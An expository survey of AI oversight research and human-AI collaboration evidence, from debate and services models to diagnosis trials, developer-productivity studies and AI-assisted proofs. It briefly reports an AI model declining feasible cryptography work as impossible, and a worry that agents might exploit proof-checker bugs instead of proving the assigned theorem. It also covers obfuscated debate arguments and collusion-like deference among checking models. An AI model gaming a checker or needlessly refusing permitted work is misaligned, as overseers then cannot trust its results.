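Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems and found a problem that better judges would not solve. A dishonest debater could often present a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but that neither could find. The honest debater could then say only that each step had a small chance of being false, and a dishonest debater could say much the same about a long, honest argument.

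Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody can work out. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that a judge would probably see through this example, but in the physics debates they saw no way to tell such arguments from honest ones, which were also long. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the sharpest disagreement over any one claim was between 100 and 96 percent confidence.

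Checking steps at random does not help much. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 has a 2 percent chance of finding it. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because a person who combines many sub-answers may be unable to tell that one is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but only if those arguments are still small compared with the computation used in training.

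The main reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), changes the rules of debate. One debater still splits the question into parts and answers them, but the other now estimates how likely each answer is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The first debater must then show that an estimate is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 parts and neither side can tell which one is false. The second debater gives each answer a 99.9 percent chance of being true, and the first cannot challenge these figures without knowing where the flaw is. Multiplied together, they give the whole argument only a 37 percent chance of being sound, so the judge has no reason to accept it.

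An honest argument can fail by the same calculation. If all 1,000 parts are true but the second debater cannot confirm them, a doubt of one in a thousand about each is enough to make the conclusion doubtful. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that can survive many small doubts, for example because several independent lines of evidence support it. Some true conclusions may have no such argument, and people could not use debate to establish them.

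### Services without a central agent

Iterated amplification and debate both train a model that can answer very general questions. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that superintelligent capability has to come from a single system. He expected a growing collection of AI services, each doing a particular job, such as translating a text or designing a part. Because services can also develop new services, the collection could extend itself to cover nearly every task, and improve faster and faster, without any single system rewriting itself or pursuing its own goals. Agents would be one kind of product it could supply.

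This extends Karnofsky's tool from a single system to a whole economy. Drexler argued that human oversight need not slow it down, because people can guide and monitor research from outside its fastest loop and keep closer control of the applications that act on the world. He also proposed an answer to a question raised about Karnofsky's design, whether a tool should predict the effects of carrying out a plan or of displaying it. A service would rate each option by what would happen if the client carried it out, so it would gain nothing by wording its advice to influence the client's choice. He admitted that competition might still favour services whose messages are perversely appealing.

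A collection of limited services could nonetheless behave like an agent once someone connects them. Suppose a drug company uses one service to forecast recruitment for a trial, another to write to hospitals, a third to divide the budget and a fourth to evaluate progress. None of them has the goal of enrolling 2,000 patients. But if each evaluation automatically triggers a new budget and new letters, the combined system will keep adjusting both until 2,000 patients have enrolled. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, each call to the model ended after moving one disk, yet together the calls carried out a plan of more than a million steps.

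Drexler replied that a system made of agents need not pursue any single goal, and that an agent-like service need not be a general agent. He also thought that services could check one another and that people could easily disrupt any collusion between them. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that such checks would work better between different models than between copies of one. They had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent. The copies deferred to the majority even when it was wrong, which weakens a check much as collusion would.

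Drexler considered the problem unsolved. He wrote that people might use AI services to build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the system as a whole needed further study. Testing each service separately would not be enough, because the agent-like behaviour in the drug company's case comes from the automatic link between evaluation and action. Requiring a person to approve each new budget would break that link, but recruitment would have to wait for the approval.

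## 2020 onwards: trials of people and AI on judgement and diagnosis

A person who must approve an AI system's work can stop a bad decision, but can also spoil a good one. Since 2020 researchers have run hundreds of experiments that bear on which happens more often. Many use tasks with a known right answer, such as sorting images or diagnosing patients, so that researchers can score people alone, AI alone and the two together.

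The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI beat people alone, but did not beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. Thomas Malone, one of the review's authors, called this shortfall "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Vaccaro added that companies tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and suggested randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

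### Where combinations gain and lose

The results behind the average vary widely. In the table, a positive number means people and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
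| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Subtasks split in advance | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

Whether the person or the AI was stronger made the largest difference. As AI improves, more tasks move from the row with a gain of 0.46 to the row with a loss of 0.54. The loss is avoidable in principle, because a person who accepted every answer from a stronger AI would match its score.

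Comparing the combinations with the better of the person or the AI alone slightly understates their value. Nobody can be sure before a trial which will do better, so a clinic that drops one may drop the wrong one. And if the two are equally good, whichever happened to score higher in the experiment will look better than it is.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. This arrangement is close to tool AI, so the results are much weaker evidence about augmentation.

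Combining people and AI worked better for creative tasks than for decisions, and the gap is too large to put down to chance. But only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creative tasks, and the gain on them could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in, so each side does some of what it does best.

Researchers can also arrange such a split deliberately. Suppose a clinic has 100 scans, 70 routine and 30 unusual. The AI reads 69 of the routine scans and 18 of the unusual ones correctly, while a doctor gets 63 and 24 right. Each would score 87 alone. If the AI takes the routine scans and the doctor takes the unusual ones, they score 93 together, and neither has to judge the other's advice. But the clinic needs a reliable way to tell the two kinds of scan apart before anyone reads them. Only three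 of the 106 experiments fixed a division like this in advance, too few to show whether it works in general.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In their 2026 review of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found more support for dividing the work. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts performed better, relative to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, than combinations that did not divide the work. But this compares different experiments, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would look important by chance.

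The newer review found a larger average loss, but this shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 standard deviations when Vaccaro and colleagues left out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 that had tested AI alone, so it does not show that generative AI makes a worse partner. AI agents did nearly all the reviewing. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. Its decisions about which papers to include differed 17 percent of the time, in cases where it could not open the full text.

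### Practice and feedback

People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included a condition with such feedback.

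Without feedback, people may not be able to learn when to overrule the AI, however carefully they think. For example, an AI that identifies animals in photographs might get 21 of 24 daytime pictures right but only 3 of 6 taken at night. A participant who learns the right answers might notice by the end that the AI does worse on the night pictures, but one who never learns them can't discover this unless they recognise the animals better than the AI does.

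Berger and colleagues compared the experiments with and without feedback:

| Condition | Combination against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations seem to help people using AI do better than either the person or the AI alone only if people can check whether the explanations turn out to be right. This may be why the 2024 review found no overall effect of explanations. An explanation can persuade people to follow the AI more often, which raises them above their unaided score when the AI is better than they are. But they will also accept its mistakes unless they have learned to tell a sound explanation from one that is only plausible.

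The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and the interval for them includes zero. No experiment in the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for trials that vary feedback directly.

They also looked at three studies with records of each answer and found that people came to agree with a better AI over time if they had useful signals about its quality. That would stop the pair from doing worse than the AI alone, but it would not by itself produce synergy, because a person who trusts the AI completely will only match it. To do better, they must also learn when not to follow it.

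People get less feedback in many jobs than in a laboratory. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went home. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn little from late or noisy feedback.

### When a weaker judge helps

A person can be worse than the AI at a task and still improve the result. Suppose each of them estimates a quantity, such as a patient's blood loss, and neither guesses too high or too low on average. The typical size of the person's error (its standard deviation) is *h*, that of the AI's error is *a*, and the correlation between the two errors is *r*. If the final estimate gives weight *w* to the person and 1 − *w* to the AI, its error variance, which is the average squared error, is

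*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rha*.

At *w* = 0 this is *a*², the AI's own error variance. The slope there is 2*a*(*rh* − *a*), so a small weight on the person lowers the error only if *rh* is less than *a*, or

*r* < *a*/*h*.

The best weight is

*w* = (*a*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*).

If a person's errors are twice as large as the AI's, with *h* = 2, *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, the condition holds because *r* is below the limit of 0.5. The best weight for the person is 0.6/4.2, or 0.14, and the error variance falls by 9 percent. If the AI improves until *a* = 0.2, the limit drops to 0.1, which is below *r*, so the person should get no weight.

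| Typical error of the AI (person's error 2, correlation 0.2) | Best weight for the person | Fall in error variance | Weight above which the person does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows how easily a person's input can go from helping to harming. With *a* = 1, averaging the two estimates, which many people would think fair, makes the error variance 45 percent larger than the AI's alone. The margin between helping and harming narrows as the AI improves.

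A low correlation between the person's errors and the AI's helps, but combining their judgements still gains little if one is much less accurate than the other. If the errors are independent and the person's are ten times as large as the AI's, the best combination cuts the error variance by only 1 percent compared with the AI alone. The largest gains come when the two are about equally good. This may partly explain the better results in creative work, because in the 2026 review people and AI scored about the same on creative tasks, while AI was clearly better at decisions.

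Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a patient has appendicitis, so a person and an AI that disagree can't average their answers. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the person 70 percent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 63 percent of the time, so the best rule is always to follow the AI, and the person's answer doesn't improve accuracy.

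That changes if the person knows when to be confident. Suppose they are sure in half the cases and right in 90 percent of those, but guessing in the rest. Following the person when they are sure and the AI otherwise gives 90 percent accuracy on one half and 80 percent on the other, or 85 percent overall. Once the AI is right 95 percent of the time in every kind of case, even the person's confident answers are less accurate than the AI's. To help with a choice like this, a person needs to be more reliable than the AI in some group of cases and have some way to recognise those cases.

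### Pooling by formula

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a formula that combines human and machine judgements, weighting each by confidence. Each test question showed two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary. One was genuine, and in the other GPT-4 had changed the results, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. For each of three pairs, 171 neuroscientists picked the version they thought was genuine and set a slider to show how sure they were.

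The AI systems were three variants of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each model's answer was the version of the text it scored as less surprising, and the difference between the two versions' scores measured its confidence. Both people and models were more accurate when their confidence was higher.

The formula adds up these signals. The person's confidence counts as a positive number *x*ₕ if they choose the first version and as a negative one if they choose the second, and the same goes for the model's confidence *x*ₘ. The estimated probability that the first version is genuine is

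1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *βₕxₕ* + *βₘxₘ*)),

where *b* corrects for any general leaning towards one side, and the weights *βₕ* and *βₘ* reflect how accurate each has been on other questions. Suppose *b* is zero, a confident neuroscientist contributes +0.8 and a model that disagrees contributes −0.5. The total is +0.3, which gives a probability of 57 percent, and the team goes with the person. If the same person were hesitant and contributed only +0.2, the total would be −0.3 and the team would go with the model.

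The neuroscientists were slightly less accurate than the models, but adding a person improved all seven teams of one, two or three models. The models tended to find the same questions hard, while people struggled with different ones, so a person contributed in a way that another copy of Llama did not. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately used the set of questions on which people were closest to the models and left out the strongest models available, because people might have nothing to add to much better models.

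The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models, covering over 2,100 written cases. The researchers simulated groups by combining diagnoses that the members had already made separately. The models together did better than 85 percent of the human diagnosticians, but when the models were wrong, a person often knew the answer. Adding a single model to a group of people, or a person to a group of models, raised accuracy, and groups with several of each were the most accurate.

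The advantage was clearest for open-ended questions, which may be because agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the pair will be right in 69 percent of the cases in which they agree. If there are 100 equally likely wrong diagnoses, two wrong answers will rarely match, and the pair will be right in more than 99 percent of the cases in which they agree. Real mistakes cluster around diseases that resemble each other, which would lower the second figure but not eliminate the difference.

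These groups were simulated by computer, so no doctor read a model's advice, examined a patient or faced the consequences of the group's verdict. The models have also improved greatly since, and the table above shows how quickly the human share of the gain can disappear as models improve.

Pooling also changes the human role, because the person supplies a judgement but a rule makes the choice and may override them without explanation. A hospital could meet a requirement to involve a doctor in every diagnosis and still leave that doctor unable to stop a mistake. Setting the rule's weights also requires past cases with known answers, which nobody has for a new kind of problem.

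### Why seeing the advice first is different

Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent judgements from people and AI. It is much less common when people see the AI's answer before deciding. The arithmetic above suggests two likely reasons.

People have to judge by intuition how much weight to give their own view. In the example with *a* = 1, any weight above 0.29 does harm, and in chess the margin for overruling a strong engine became similarly narrow.

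Seeing the AI's answer also makes a person's judgement less independent of it. If the correlation between their errors and the AI's rose from 0.2 before they looked to 0.5 afterwards, it would have reached the limit of *a*/*h*, and their opinion would add nothing to the AI's, even if it was no less accurate than before. A clinic can protect against this by having doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's. It then has two separate opinions, and can combine them by formula or treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate further.

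### Doctors with and without a language model

A 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only their usual resources. The two groups' median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 and 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, according to the medical reference service epocrates, but access to it barely improved the doctors' scores.

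The doctors may not have overruled good advice. They could use the model as much or as little as they liked, and asking it one narrow question is less useful than giving it the whole case. Either way, giving doctors access to a capable model was not enough. epocrates names radiology as the exception, where doctors and AI work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This fits the pattern in the 2024 review.

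*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the trials of clinicians working with language models. In trials that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently do better than the model by itself. Clinicians wrote better documents with a model's help, but about 26 to 36 percent of those documents still had factual errors. In the three studies that measured time, work took 0.4 minutes longer on average with a model's help, with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Wang and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary and want larger trials in ordinary clinical work, with interfaces that show uncertainty and make answers easier to check.

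Other recent studies compare doctors with models directly, without testing the two together. One, published in *Science* in April 2026, used 76 cases from an emergency department. At the first assessment, when least is known about a patient, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1 percent of cases and doctors did so in 50.0 to 55.3 percent, according to epocrates. Reviewers graded the answers without knowing their source. The model worked only from text, whereas a doctor in the department can also see the patient.

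### Microsoft's simulated patients

Doctors usually reach a diagnosis in steps, asking questions and ordering tests as they learn more. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a test of this process. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and cut each down to a few opening sentences. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and failing lungs. A doctor or an AI system can then ask about the patient, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis.

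A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper, releasing a finding only in answer to a specific question. If the published case did not mention a test, the model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result does not reveal that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Doctors checked 508 of its replies, questioned eight, and found none that revealed the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. An answer graded 4 or higher counts as correct because it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

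Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and the fifth checks the others for consistency. In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9 percent of cases correctly, at an estimated $2,397 per case for visits and tests. A group of American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 20 percent correctly at $2,963 per case.

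In October 2026 Microsoft published a fuller study in *Science* and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist doctors with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the materials were textbooks and internet searches, and that the doctors scored 22 percent on the hard cases without them.

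None of these groups paired a doctor with MAI-DxO, so the study shows the gap in performance between doctors and the system on this test, but not whether either would do better working together than alone.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how much a doctor could add by choosing between their own final diagnosis and MAI-DxO's. If the doctor's mistakes on the hard cases are independent of MAI-DxO's, the doctor is right and MAI-DxO wrong in 0.36 × 0.17, or 6 percent, of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.64 × 0.83, or 53 percent. A doctor who always chose the right answer when either was right would raise the score from 83 to 89 percent. A doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would replace almost nine right answers with wrong ones for each wrong answer they corrected. On the typical cases, a doctor could add at most about 9 points by choosing between the two.

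Besides choosing between finished answers, a doctor could help as a case unfolds step by step. The doctor might suggest a question the system would not have asked, and the reply could change the system's diagnosis. The *Science* study did not test this kind of help.

It is also unclear how far the scores apply outside the simulation. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and that neither took part. Outperforming generalists who worked alone is also far short of medical superintelligence, which Microsoft describes as the ability to outperform the strongest human-run health systems in reasoning and coordination at every stage of care.

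Some models may also have been trained on the published cases. Nori and colleagues tried to prevent this from affecting their results by holding out the 56 newest cases, many of which were published after their models' training data ended. That protection is weaker for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

Most of the performance came from the underlying models. According to Сизов, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases, and Microsoft's panel of five roles added about four points. The panel helped other models more, raising GPT-5.5 from 72 to almost 87 percent and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46 to almost 69. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent with or without the panel. Human doctors help each other by arguing against the favourite diagnosis, and a model playing that role was already useful on the hard cases.

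Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will get their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The hospital would need another group of patients, whose doctors see MAI-DxO's advice, to find out whether doctors should see it.

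## 2023 onwards: people and AI in software, mathematics and science

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that biology does not fix what people can do. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before writing, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. AI is another tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI. By this standard, Microsoft's diagnosis studies made too easy a comparison, because they tested MAI-DxO against doctors who did not have its help. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform people with tools at only a few real-world tasks. They predicted, for example, that AI would not forecast elections much better than trained teams using simple software.

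The usual reply is that an AI system can use the same tools, faster and without waiting for a person. Suppose a mathematician and an AI agent both have a program that tests a conjecture in two seconds. The mathematician needs five minutes to study each result and choose the next test, so they can run about 95 tests in an eight-hour day. An agent that needs ten seconds to choose can run 7,200 in 24 hours. To make more progress per day, the mathematician would need each test to be, on average, more useful than about 76 of the agent's.

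### Developers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with programmers on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in.

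Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. This mistake may matter more than the slowdown, because better models could remove the slowdown, but people who can't tell whether AI is helping them won't know when to stop using it.

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of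 those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on 70 of them and 80 percent on the other 30. If the developer submits only the 70, the trial will show a saving of 5 percent, though the saving over all 100 is 27.5 percent. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

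The second trial also increasingly tested a different way of working. Developers in the first had mostly written code with AI beside them, but by the second many gave a task to an agent and did something else until it finished, and some ran several agents at once. If an agent works for an hour and the developer then spends ten minutes checking the result, it is unclear whether the task took ten minutes or 70.

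Neither trial included an AI working alone, so neither could test for synergy. METR evaluates agents separately. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Who did what in 2026

In mathematics, AI at first needed a lot of steering. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the right area might have found any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve added breadth, since few people are expert in that many areas. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an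 engineer at the verification company Galois similarly reports that, in proofs about software, Claude could complete many complex steps independently but still needed a human "project manager".

By the second half of 2026 the AI was doing much more of the work:

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who found the main idea | How people know it is right | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster 3SUM and shortest paths (October) | The field, which had long worked on both | An internal Anthropic model | Two specialists reworked the proof | The same two specialists |
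| Attack on HAWK (July) | Anthropic | Claude | The attack runs | Anthropic |
| Attack on shortened AES (July) | An Anthropic researcher | Claude | Two researchers checked it for nearly a month | Anthropic |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge | Alpöge set the direction; Claude went much further | Programs checked the steps, experts the statement | Nobody yet |
| Proofs about 123 software libraries (October) | Anthropic and Theorem | Claude | A program checks the proofs | Little new theory to explain |

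3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, a clever method takes about *n*² steps. The shortest-paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points. Most experts believed that nobody could lower either exponent, largely because many people had tried and failed, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For each problem, some 15 to 20 others can be solved faster if and only if it can.

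Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible, because even ignoring all other overhead, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method halved the work. But the results refute both beliefs, with one new way to multiply a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one when only some entries of the answer are needed.

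Alman and Vassilevska Williams said on the first page of their paper that they had received the proof from Anthropic, whose model had found it. They simplified it, removed its reliance on random choices, added missing citations and made it readable for other researchers.

Vassilevska Williams had thought of the same approach years earlier, and her student Shyan Akmal had tried it with several known formulas for fast multiplication, but not the one that works. His notes had been untouched since 2023. After seeing the model's proof, she gave the notes and two published papers to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each refuted a set of related conjectures in under half an hour and, after a second prompt, produced the algorithm from which the rest follows. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its attempts.

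Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to measuring what people add. The researchers had the approach but had not finished, the public models could not find the approach, and together they finished in little more than an hour. That looks like synergy, though she ran each model only once with the notes and already knew that the approach would work. The stronger internal model apparently reached the result from published work without needing the researchers' notes, much as stronger chess engines left less for their human partners to correct.

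### Encouragement as a contribution

HAWK is a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found a way to exploit a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics after about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack reduced the expected work to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which removes much of its appeal.

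The researcher who ran the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly contributed project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Claude worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. In chess teams, the human partner had resolved such disagreements. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the AI as helping, but on Anthropic's account the researcher mostly had the supporting role.

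Anthropic's other target was AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study shortened versions to measure its security margin. At first Claude declined to try, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher told it that models tend to treat the problem as impossible, and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days the researcher sent three substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography. They told Claude to stop looking for easy attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to find something worth publishing.

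Claude then found an attack on seven-round AES that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The previous attack had to try 256 possible values in one step. Claude devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same whichever value is correct, so the new attack skips that step. It still needs far too much data to be practical.

The researcher's persistence was valuable, but it required no special knowledge, and a developer could write the same three messages into a program. Checking the attack was much harder to automate. Claude took a week to find it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Even if discovery were instant, the process would still take about four weeks instead of five, an example of Amdahl's law. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can generate a key, run the attack program and see whether it recovers the key.

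### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to a known estimate.

He gave them mathematical direction as well as encouragement. In the statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he had them combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

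His example starts from the mathematician Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The proof counts how many times over a function is zero at a point, which requires something like calculus, and ordinary whole numbers don't allow that. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating the count with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each standing in for one repetition. Claude suggested that a sum over the numbers up to *X* needs a chain of length √*X*, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

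Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, was attempting the same problem. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made Masullo's draft of more than 900 pages public on the same day. Within hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). One draft is weak evidence of what people can do without AI.

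### Twenty lines to read

Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, yet mathematicians accepted it within a day. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. By comparison, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 129 pages, and Anthropic notes that verifying it took months.

They could do so because Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, describe their checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof. Specialists in Lean and number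 theory had already examined the statement.

No program can do that last job, because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the about twenty lines a person still has to read. The central line states that if the zeta function is zero at a number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even whole number, then the real part of *s* is ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since the function is zero at −2.

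The exception for 1 is needed because the function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction gives it an arbitrary value of about −0.977. An early version of the statement lacked the exception, and two mathematicians pointed out the danger that, if the arbitrary value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem could then pass every automatic check.

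Understanding the twenty lines also requires reading the definitions elsewhere in Mathlib that their terms depend on. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof of about 76,000 lines, built on a different version of Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main definitions matched but some of the underlying ones did not, and said that nobody had formally checked whether the two versions were equivalent.

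The checking programs can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding them during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unprompted, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. People then have to trust that proof and its assumptions, which is much less to trust than 17 million lines.

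The same division of labour suits software. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense proofs, because the checker will reject them and the model will have to try again. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. Human experts had needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating-system kernel.

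People still have to decide which properties matter. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A payment program could have that property and still send every payment to the wrong account. A proof covers only the properties someone has stated, and stating everything a bank wants from its software is much harder than stating the Riemann hypothesis.

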